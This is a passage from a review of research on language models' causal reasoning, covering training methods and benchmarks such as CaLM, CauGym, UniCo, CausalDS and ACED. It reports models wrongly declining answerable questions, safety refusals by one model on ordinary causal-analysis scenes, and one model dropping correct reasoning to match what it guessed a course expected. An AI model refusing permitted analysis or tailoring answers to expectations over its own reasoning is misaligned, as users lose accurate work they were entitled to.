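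When Chen, Peng and colleagues challenged the models in CaLM with adversarial prompts, the models were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. In the debates, however, models changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse. This may be because specific criticism is more useful than general doubt, but the debating models were also newer and trained to reason.

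The models' stated confidence was of little use in deciding which answers to check, because both models were about as confident when wrong as when right. The debates corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. Starting a debate only when the first model was unsure would have lowered accuracy by 5.7%.

Vamosi and Forkert did not test whether a second attempt by the same model, with no opponent, would work as well. The yes/no format also makes the task easier, because when two models disagree, one of them has the right answer and they only have to settle on it. If they disagreed about the size of an ATE, both could be wrong.

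## Training models on causal questions, and whether it carries to larger graphs

Training on causal questions can raise a model's scores much more than a better prompt does. Such training is why the 14-billion-parameter model scored 99.0% on CaLM's ATE questions, and similar training raised Qwen3-4B's score on UniCo's from 32.1% to 62.0%. But in both cases the training questions came from the test's own generator or a close copy of it. The models may have learned a rule that works on any graph, or only how to handle one kind of question. Testing them on larger graphs and differently written questions can help show which.

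Researchers have tried three main kinds of training. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce answers, with or without worked steps. In preference training, it learns to favour good answers over bad ones. In reinforcement learning, it attempts each question, and a program rewards attempts that reach the right answer.

### Longer chains

Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) directly tested transfer to longer chains in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*. They trained a language model with 67 million parameters from scratch on a single rule: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The model was less than a hundredth of the size of the Llama models in the candy experiment, and its training data contained no other information about causes.

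Each training question listed the links of a chain of three to six variables and asked whether one variable causes another. Some chains had arrows pointing the other way, so the answer was not always yes. After training, the model did well on longer chains, on chains with the links listed in reverse order, and on graphs with branches.

This is good evidence that the model learned a rule that extends to longer chains. A model that only checked which variable came first in the text would fail on the reversed chains, and one that had memorised short chains would fail on long ones.

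However, the rule covers only whether a path of arrows exists, not how large an effect is. It can even be wrong about whether there is an effect, as in the earlier example of a vaccine that raises antibody levels but protects nobody.

### From the links to the whole, and back

Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, trained models on pairs of questions about the same case, one about what happened and one about what would have happened if the cause had been different. They used both imitation and preference training. In one version of the preference training, the model learned from whole dialogues containing both questions, so the feedback depended on how the two answers fit together.

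Judging whether a cause was necessary requires both answers, so Hüyük and colleagues score models with a necessity inconsistency rate, the share of all cases in which the model's answers imply the wrong verdict about necessity. Cases without the cause can't count as errors, because necessity doesn't arise in them. A sufficiency inconsistency rate does the same for cases where neither the cause nor the effect occurred.

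These rates show mistakes that an average can hide. Suppose a cause and its effect both occur in 100 cases, and the cause was necessary in 50 of them. A model that judged it necessary only in the other 50 would correctly estimate the probability of necessity as 0.5 but be wrong about every case. The PNS estimates in the candy experiment can hide mistakes in the same way.

To test transfer, Hüyük and colleagues trained models on some cause-effect pairs and tested them on others:

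| Pairs in training | Pair in the test |
|---|---|
| A→B | A→C (same cause) |
| A→C | B→C (same effect) |
| A→B and B→C | A→C (links to whole) |
| A→C and one link | The other link (whole to links) |

After training, the models generalized much better from the links to the whole than from the whole to a link. These two directions resemble composition and decomposition, although the models answered yes/no questions and never multiplied or divided effects.

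Part of the difference may come from the problem itself. If A affects C only through B, knowing how B responds to A and how C responds to B always determines how C responds to A. But how B responds to A can't always be inferred from how C responds to A and to B. If C would occur whatever happened to B, that inference is impossible, much as a missing factor can't be recovered by dividing by zero. The weaker transfer to links is therefore not clear evidence that models are worse at the reasoning involved.

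### Accuracy as more of the graph matters

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures how accuracy changes with the size of a calculation, using Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each question gives a graph of ten yes/no variables with all its probabilities, then asks for the probabilities of one variable after an intervention on another. Answers must be correct to within 0.01. Calculating an ATE would take two such answers.

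Most questions need only part of the graph. After removing the arrows into the intervened variable, Lu and colleagues counted the outcome and every variable that still affects it, directly or indirectly. They left out questions where the intervention made no difference to the rounded answer. The table shows accuracy by the number of variables that matter:

| Model | 1–2 variables | 3–4 variables | 5–10 variables |
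|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 24.3% | 10.4% | 3.7% |
| 3B, imitation | 97.7% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| 3B, reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| 7B, before training | 61.5% | 52.0% | 16.1% |
| 7B, imitation | 99.1% | 13.1% | 16.4% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 91.6% | 58.6% |
| 32B, before training | 99.9% | 91.9% | 52.0% |
| 32B, imitation | 99.7% | 45.9% | 22.1% |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 100.0% | 99.4% | 85.6% |

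The questions in the first column require almost no causal reasoning. They have only two variables, so the intervened variable is the outcome's only direct cause, and the answer is already given in the question. All the trained models learned to find it, but most did far worse when they had to combine probabilities.

The imitation models had to answer without writing any steps, so their low scores partly reflect that restriction. The 32B model scored 89.4% overall before training, when it could write out its work, and 69.8% after imitation training without steps. The imitation models' answers to harder questions were often close but outside the 0.01 limit, which suggests they had learned to estimate the result instead of calculating it.

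A model can have a general rule and still become less accurate on problems with more steps, because small error rates add up, as in the candy problem. The kinds of mistakes it makes are better evidence of whether it has the rule than the drop in accuracy alone.

### Which mistakes cause the fall

When several variables affect the outcome, a model has to sum out the unknown ones, which means averaging over their possible values. In one question, v5 and the intervened variable v2 both affect v1, and v5 has a 51% chance of being 1. With v2 set to 0, the chance that v1 is 1 is 0.17 if v5 is 0 and 0.78 if v5 is 1. The answer is 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.78 × 0.51 = 0.48.

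If v5 had causes of its own, the model would first have to work out the probability of each value of v5 in the same way. Working from the most distant causes towards the outcome keeps each sum short. Summing over every combination of eight yes/no variables at once takes 256 products, compared with about 16 if the model sums them out one at a time on a simple chain.

The 7B model tried the large sum on a question about an observation. Summing out the three variables required eight products for each probability, but the model wrote only four. It also did not divide by the probability of what had been observed. The two probabilities it gave, 0.04 and 0.66, should have added up to 1.

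Lu and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, classify 80 replies from each model before and after reinforcement learning. These are the results for intervention questions where five or more variables matter:

| | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums out variables step by step | 11% | 0% | 40% | 98% | 83% | 94% |
| Sums over direct causes only | 49% | 4% | 53% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
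| One large sum | 13% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| No summing at all | 28% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Contains a mistake in the derivation | 95% | 61% | 85% | 48% | 29% | 33% |

Before training, about half of the 7B model's replies averaged over the outcome's direct causes and went no further back. GPT-4o also sometimes stopped too early in the candy problem. Reinforcement learning almost eliminated this error in the 7B model. On questions about observations, the main change was that the share of replies using one large sum fell from 63% to 1%.

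Derivation mistakes include dropping terms, assuming that related variables are independent, and treating an intervention as an observation. These mistakes became much less common in the 7B model, so its higher accuracy probably comes from better reasoning as well as better arithmetic.

The 32B model's improvement is harder to explain this way. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 52.0% to 85.6%, but the share of replies with a derivation mistake did not fall. The model may have improved mainly by copying probabilities more accurately and making fewer arithmetic errors. The classifications are also rough, since a researcher who checked 30 of o4-mini's judgements about derivation mistakes agreed with 25 of them.

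Some arithmetic errors don't affect the final answer because it only has to be accurate to two decimal places. In the v1 example, the 7B model calculated the chance that v1 is 0 as 0.5179 instead of 0.5189, but both round to 0.52.

### Why reinforcement learning failed with the smallest model

Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does successfully. The model made 32 attempts at each training question, with up to 80% of the reward depending on the answer and the rest on its format. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question, so if all 32 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing about how to get the right one. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question would fail all 32 attempts nearly three-quarters of the time.

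The 3B model rarely succeeded when it tried to calculate. In one printed reply, it had to find the probabilities of v2 after an intervention on v8, v2's only direct cause. The answer, 0.97 and 0.03, was in the question. The model treated the intervention as an observation, averaged over an irrelevant variable and made an arithmetic error, ending with 0.33 and 0.31.

A model like this does better by answering without calculating, because such answers are often right on the easiest questions. The 3B model learned to do this, and four times as much training raised its overall accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.0%.

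The 7B model succeeded often enough to learn from its attempts. Lu and colleagues also trained it to imitate correct step-by-step solutions that it had produced before training. This raised its score to 70.3% on questions where three or four variables matter, but to only 21.6% where five or more do, compared with 58.6% after reinforcement learning. This may be partly because the original model produced few correct solutions to hard questions. In reinforcement learning, a model can start to solve harder questions as it improves, and learn from those too.

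### Did the models learn about interventions?

The 32B model improved just as much on intervention questions when its training included none of them. It scored 97.5% after training on observation questions and 97.4% after training on intervention questions. The 7B model scored 87.5% and 90.4%, respectively. Both models seem to have learned mainly how to organise a probability calculation. They must already have had some ability to handle interventions, because training on observation questions would not have taught them to remove arrows from the causal graph.

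Transfer in the other direction was weaker. After training on interventions, the 7B model scored 39.7% on observation questions, compared with 57.4% after training on observations. As in UniCo, observation questions often require working backwards, which these intervention questions never require.

No model learned to answer the counterfactual questions; the best score was 18.1%. The standard method is to make a second copy of the graph for the imagined situation, with the same noise as the first. Lu and colleagues found no attempt at this in the replies they read, and explaining the method in the prompt didn't help. But on simple counterfactuals from CLadder, which use fixed rules instead of probabilities, the 32B model scored 99.0% before training. This suggests that it could work out what would follow from a different cause, but couldn't infer the likely noise from what had happened and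 reuse it in the imagined situation.

The training and test graphs all had ten variables. The test graphs were new, so the models did not simply memorise them, but the experiment can't show whether the method would extend to a graph with 20 variables. Training on graphs of up to six variables and testing on larger ones would address this more directly.

### Five training methods on one kind of question

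In CauGym, Chen, Chen and Lu compared five methods on the same model, a 14B version of Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training questions covered seven causal quantities. After a short round of imitation to get it started, the model went through one of the five methods, each using 3,500 questions:

| Training | ATE | All seven quantities | Must adjust for a confounder | Irrelevant numbers added |
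|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting round only | 63.4% | 51.0% | 39.2% | 50.1% |
| SFT (imitation) | 85.2% | 70.2% | 53.9% | 66.3% |
| DPO (preference) | 65.6% | 52.4% | 39.0% | 48.3% |
| KTO (preference) | 71.6% | 57.4% | 38.2% | 51.3% |
| PPO (reinforcement) | 97.2% | 92.1% | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| GRPO (reinforcement) | 99.0% | 93.5% | 86.5% | 92.0% |

The last two columns cover all seven quantities. Reinforcement learning performed far better on every measure. Preference training helped little, perhaps because some of its "bad" examples reached the right answer and were only wordy or incomplete.

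Much of the ATE gain may have come from preventing broken answers, such as those that repeat themselves or give irrelevant explanations. On CaLM, the starting model got 30% of ATE questions wrong. Broken answers accounted for 28 of those 30 percentage points, and choosing the wrong variables to adjust for accounted for only one. After GRPO, there were no broken answers. A broken answer could still hide a causal mistake, so the results on confounding are better evidence of improved reasoning.

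Chen, Chen and Lu also removed the instruction that names the causal quantity and reworded the questions. The imitation model's average fell from 70.2% to 39.5%, only about six points above the starting model on the same questions. It had apparently learned to match the name of a quantity to a procedure. The two reinforcement-learning models averaged 89.6%, so they could usually identify the quantity from the question alone.

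This ability depended on the details of training. A second GRPO model, which got no reward for following the reasoning format, scored 94.1% on CaLM but only 65.1% without the instruction. A third, trained only on questions with realistic variable names, scored 89.1% and 52.7%. Models that score high on the standard questions can therefore differ greatly in how well they understand the question.

In another test, each question lacked two necessary probabilities, and the prompt instructed the model to reply that information was missing if it couldn't solve the problem. The GRPO model did so 86.5% of the time, but a model that always gave that reply would score 100%. Adding solvable questions would test whether the model can tell when information is missing.

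Starting ability seemed to matter here too. These are the average scores of five models before any training and after GRPO:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.1% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.4% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.3% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 27.2% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 29.6% | 91.6% |

The two weakest models at the start were also the weakest at the end, which is consistent with the results from Lu and colleagues. There were only five models, so other differences between them could also explain this.

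The gains were smaller on tests from other generators. The 14B model gained 66 percentage points on CaLM, which Chen, Chen and Lu had used as the pattern for their training questions. It gained 14 points on CLadder, from 57.7% to 71.9%, and 4 points on CLEAR, a test about causal graphs. Its score hardly changed on CausalProbe-E, which asks about causes in ordinary language. Some of the improvement carried over to other tests, but much of it was specific to CaLM's kind of question.

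CauGym doesn't test larger graphs either. Its training graphs have up to ten variables, while its own test graphs have at most eight.

### Training on a wider range of questions

Dai and colleagues designed UniCo to prevent a model from learning only one format. The model learned by imitating worked solutions to 66,603 questions of 18 types, posed in symbols, code and prose. Three larger open models wrote the solutions, each attempting every question twice. The training set included a correct solution if there was one, and a wrong one if all six attempts failed.

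| Model | ATE before | ATE after | Observed difference before | Observed difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 62.0% | 21.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.9% | 62.8% | 23.4% | 49.5% |
| Olmo3-7B | 29.6% | 43.6% | 21.0% | 28.8% |

Both trained Qwen models did much better than the untrained Qwen3-32B, which scored 38.9% on the ATE. Their scores on direct and indirect effects rose from 6–13% to 41–51%.

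More reliable probability calculations could account for much of this. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on conditional probabilities rose from 41.7% to 69.0%. With the new figure, the earlier calculation, which assumes two independent conditional probabilities, gives an expected accuracy of 48% on the observed difference, close to the actual 45.5%. But the model also improved from 38.2% to 84.0% at judging whether a set of variables satisfies the back-door criterion, which requires no arithmetic. Its starting score on that task was below chance, so some of the gain may come from understanding the question format.

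Dai and colleagues then compared UniCo with two rival training sets, CauGym's and CDCR, which reuses questions from CLadder. They trained the same models on each and tested them on seven other benchmarks, including CaLM, CLadder and CounterBench:

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 59.6% | 56.8% |
| CDCR | 53.6% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| CauGym | 60.2% | 63.3% | 57.3% |
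| UniCo | 68.1% | 68.7% | 62.0% |

UniCo's average advantage over the rival data was 8.1 percentage points, about the same as its advantage over no training, because CDCR lowered the scores of both Qwen models. Its advantage over CauGym alone was 6.0 points. The experiment compared training data rather than the best available methods, since all the models learned by imitation, which had worked much less well than reinforcement learning in CauGym.

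The gains on outside tests were uneven. Qwen3-4B improved by 17 points on counterfactual questions about computer code, a format UniCo also uses, and by 15 points on Corr2Cause, which asks what causes can be inferred from correlations. It gained 8 points on CLadder. UniCo's questions about which variables are independent may have helped with Corr2Cause, but the two differ enough that the gain suggests the model learned more than a question format.

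A smaller experiment supports using varied data. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 5,000 questions. Training on a single format raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on that format but only 7.6 on the other two. On average, a mixed set of the same size produced larger gains than a set limited to one format or one level of causal question, even on tests of that same format or level.

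UniCo training also made models' answers more consistent with their written reasoning. On medical questions, Dai and colleagues altered the reasoning partway through and checked whether the rest of the reply followed from the change. Qwen3-4B passed 31.2% of the time before training and 94.6% after. This transfer is useful, but a model can follow its stated reasoning and still calculate an effect incorrectly.

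UniCo's training and test graphs are different, but both have 3 to 10 variables, and Dai and colleagues do not report accuracy by graph size. Qwen3-4B's 62.0% accuracy could therefore combine high accuracy on small graphs with much lower accuracy on large ones. UniCo's generator could produce test graphs with 15 variables, and testing the model on them would show whether it had learned a method from training on smaller graphs that also works on larger ones.

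## Estimating treatment effects from data with code

In tests such as UniCo and CaLM, models had to do the arithmetic themselves, using probabilities stated in the question. An analyst usually starts from a table of records and uses a computer for the calculations, and a model that can write and run programs can do the same. It still has to choose what to adjust for, choose an estimation method and recognise when the data can't answer the question.

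### How CausalDS builds its datasets

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, test these skills on 953 invented scenes. They create each scene in four steps:

1. A program draws a causal graph from a catalogue of small shapes, such as a chain or a confounded pair, and sometimes attaches one or two more.
2. A language model names the variables and writes a story about them, and an automatic check looks for links that the story omits or reverses.
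3. The program gives each variable a rule and uses the rules to generate a table of data.
4. In harder versions, the program replaces some variables with noisy measurements and reveals the true values for only 4% to 15% of the rows.

The true ATE comes from running the rules many times with the treatment forced on, then forced off. The tested model gets the story, the data and a question, but not the rules, and runs its programs on an isolated computer.

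Some questions have no answer because an unobserved variable confounds the treatment and the outcome, and no other variables in the graph make it possible to identify the effect. The correct response is to decline to give an estimate.

### From question to estimate

One task asks for an ATE and a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The graph has a confounder of treatment and outcome, so the model should adjust for it. But the main table contains only noisy measurements of the treatment and the confounder. A separate file gives the true values for 1,600 of the table's rows.

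The next difficulty is finding comparable cases. If we sort the cases into ten equal groups by the value of the confounder, everyone in five groups got the treatment and no one in a sixth did, so only four groups contain both treated and untreated cases. Any estimate for the whole population therefore depends on an assumption about the other six groups.

| Method | Estimated ATE |
|---|---|
| Fit a straight line or simple curve to the 1,600 rows | 0.34 to 0.41 |
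| Fit a more flexible curve | 0.11 |
| Reconstruct the confounder from its measurements, then adjust | 0.20 or 0.82 |

The true ATE is 0.42. All these methods adjust for the right variable, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than seven. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, estimated it at 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on three attempts.

An analyst could reasonably reply that these data don't settle the question. CausalDS would mark that reply wrong, because it uses only the graph to determine whether a question is answerable.

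### Pass rate and normalised error

The pass rate covers questions with a definite right answer, such as the sign of an effect, along with decisions about whether to answer at all. If a model gives a number for an answerable question, the number gets a normalised error instead:

Normalised error = |true value − estimate| / (1 + |true value|)

Adding 1 to the divisor stops small effects from producing enormous errors, but it also makes the measure lenient. In the hospital example, answering with the observed difference of −0.04 instead of the ATE of +0.2 gives an error of only 0.24 / 1.2 = 0.2. A low normalised error is therefore weak evidence that a model adjusted correctly.

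Interval scoring is much harsher. It adds the interval's width to 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true ATE, then divides by the same amount as before. In one task with a true ATE of −0.121, Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. After the division, the estimate's error is 0.09 and the interval's is about 2.7.

Only 39% of the models' 95% intervals for causal effects contained the true value. Leban and colleagues conclude that in most of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow. But they count an estimate as good if its normalised error is at most 0.25, so Fable's estimate of −0.017 counts as good even though it misses most of the effect.

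### How the models rank

Twelve models took two exams three times each. The realistic exam has 100 tasks in proportions based partly on real studies. The hard exam has 200, mostly with very noisy measurements. These are the results for nine of the models, where a lower overall score is better:

| Model | Realistic: overall | Pass rate | Median error | Hard: overall | Pass rate | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
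| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 | 96.1% | 0.084 | 0.73 | 90.4% | 0.155 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.27 | 72.8% | 0.080 | 0.56 | 73.0% | 0.121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.28 | 78.7% | 0.140 | 0.96 | 64.5% | 0.232 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.28 | 73.5% | 0.149 | 0.64 | 83.9% | 0.140 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.29 | 68.6% | 0.103 | 0.63 | 85.4% | 0.125 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 66.7% | 0.099 | 0.97 | 64.0% | 0.221 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35 | 81.4% | 0.186 | 1.14 | 65.2% | 0.275 |
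| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 81.0% | 0.223 | 1.42 | 69.0% | 0.437 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.66 | 59.2% | 0.267 | 1.59 | 47.4% | 1.022 |

GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The median error combines errors on estimates and intervals, and on the realistic exam it also includes errors on ordinary predictions.

GPT-6 Astra led the realistic exam mainly because it declined to answer unanswerable questions. Several other models got nearly all the answerable pass-rate questions right but also answered about half of the unanswerable ones.

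On the hard exam, GLM 5.3 came first overall with only the fifth-best pass rate. GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate but came fourth because of its intervals. Wrongly declining to answer loses 1 point, while a bad interval can lose up to 10, so some of GLM's lead may come from the roughly 10 of 93 numerical questions to which it gave no valid answer. Astra answered all 93. When Leban and colleagues scored intervals by their median instead of their average, Fable moved into first place and GLM fell to fourth.

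GPT-5.5 had the third-best pass rate on the realistic exam but ranked eleventh overall. Its point estimates were nearly as accurate as Astra's, with an average error of 0.141 compared with Astra's 0.125, but its average interval error was almost three times as large as Astra's.

For the ATE alone, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest median error on the realistic exam (0.059) and Fable had the lowest on the hard exam (0.105). Fable's results on the two exams aren't fully comparable because safety refusals left it without some answers on the realistic exam, while Leban and colleagues removed scenes that triggered its refusals before building the hard exam.

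Small differences in the realistic ranking mean little. When Leban and colleagues simulated drawing new sets of tasks, GPT-6 Astra stayed at or near the top and GPT-5.5 and Gemma stayed near the bottom, but the results did not separate the models ranked second to seventh.

### Knowing when there is no answer

Poor numerical estimates or intervals caused 52% of failures, and wrong decisions, most often answering an unanswerable question, caused 43%. Only about 5% came from the tools, so the models rarely failed because they couldn't write working programs.

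In a typical case, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it affects erosion only through irrigation and shares no causes with erosion. Under an extra assumption, an instrument reveals the average effect among farmers whose decision to irrigate depends on the subsidy, but not the ATE, which is the average effect among all farmers.

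GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised this on all three attempts. Seven of the twelve models got it wrong every time. One of the seven, Kimi K2.6, worked out the correct reasoning but abandoned it because it guessed that the question came from a course that expected a simpler answer.

Models also declined questions that they could have answered. In a front-door graph, an unobserved variable confounds the treatment and the outcome, but the whole effect passes through an observed mediator that this variable doesn't influence. An analyst can estimate the treatment's effect on the mediator, estimate the mediator's effect on the outcome while adjusting for the treatment, and combine the two. If the mediator is a yes/no variable, the ATE is the product of the two effects. GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.5 declined to answer one front-door question about an indirect effect on all three attempts, because they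 assumed that the unobserved confounder made the effect impossible to estimate.

The average pass rate on the hard exam's front-door tasks was 40.8%. This overstates how often models gave up, because a wrong refusal counts towards the pass rate and a numerical answer doesn't.

### Checking a complete analysis

*CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an analysis that runs without errors also gives the right estimate. Models write programs for 100 synthetic datasets, each suited to one of four standard research designs, such as using instrumental variables or comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff. An answer counts as correct if it is within 50% of the estimate from a reference program run on the same data.

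Seven models produced 426 analyses that ran. Of these, 40 gave a wrong estimate and 26 gave no identifiable estimate, for a failure rate of 15.5%, or 27.2% with a 10% tolerance. Individual models got between 10 and 88 of the 100 datasets right. In an earlier trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, from programs that ran without errors.

Zhang and colleagues also separated choosing a design from carrying it out. Nine models read descriptions of real studies and committed to a design, then applied it to synthetic data with the same structure. They got both the estimate and its standard error right 15.0% of the time. Giving them the reference design raised this to 51.5%.

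This suggests that choosing the design was a large part of the difficulty. But the reference also specified details such as units and how to calculate the standard error, so some of the gain may come from matching those conventions. Even with this help, nearly half of the analyses failed.

### Choosing experiments and acting on them

In CausalDS and CausalVerify, the model works with data that someone else has collected. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lets models run their own experiments. In the Repair part of the test, a production system such as a greenhouse is performing badly. It has about 25 controls, and the model has 15 experiments to find a fix. To pass, the model must achieve at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the causes of the problem.

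GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The GPT-6 models usually tested the right controls but ran a working fix in only about half of the cases. When they didn't run one, it was often because they missed the right dose or a second control. Models that found a working fix nearly always recommended it.

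Finding a fix doesn't require much reasoning about a graph. A simple program that ranked controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working fix 51% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The program did poorly at explaining the causes, so correct explanations are better evidence of causal understanding than working fixes.

The models rank differently in the Query part, where the question specifies which effect or decision matters. In their best setups, Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% right, Gemini 90%, and GPT-6 Astra 77%. Chen and colleagues allowed only four turns per question, which may have hurt models that work in many small steps.

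### Path length and combined effects

None of these tests deliberately varies the number of links between cause and effect. CausalDS sometimes makes its graphs larger by adding shapes, but an extra shape may not lie between the treatment and the outcome. On the hard exam, the average pass rate was higher with two extra shapes (66.4%) than with one (56.9%), although the mix of tasks also differed. ACED's Query graphs have 10 to 30 variables. Models did worse on the larger graphs when listing all the causes or effects of a variable, but this task requires following arrows, not calculating how effects combine.

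No task gives a model several local effects and asks it to combine them into the global effect. Some Repair tasks require two fixes at once, and no model solved more than 6% of those with two independent causes. But using two controls together is different from multiplying effects along a path. CausalDS has mediation questions but scores each part of an effect separately. CausalVerify leaves out mediation.

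Data also usually make it unnecessary to combine effects along the causal graph. If a trial assigns a drug at random, the drug's effect on strokes is the difference in stroke rates between the two groups. A model can calculate this without knowing about any intermediate steps, such as the drug's effect on blood pressure. Front-door questions are the main exception, but a program can do the multiplication once the model has chosen the method.

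The best evidence here about reasoning over a graph comes from CausalDS questions that can be answered from the story alone. Models reconstructed the graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts on the realistic exam, so they can read simple causal structures from text. The hard exam has 23 pass-rate questions of this kind, most of them about whether an effect can be estimated and how. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on them, GPT-5.5 87.2%, GLM 5.3 77.5% and Gemma 4 26B 50.0%. GPT-5.5 did well on these questions but gave poor intervals elsewhere, which shows that a model can reason well over a graph and still estimate intervals poorly.

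Researchers could make composition necessary by splitting the data. One table could record a randomised drug and blood pressure for one group of patients, and another could record blood pressure and strokes for a second group. Neither table alone would give the drug's effect on strokes, so the model would have to realise it should combine the two effects, even if software did the multiplication.
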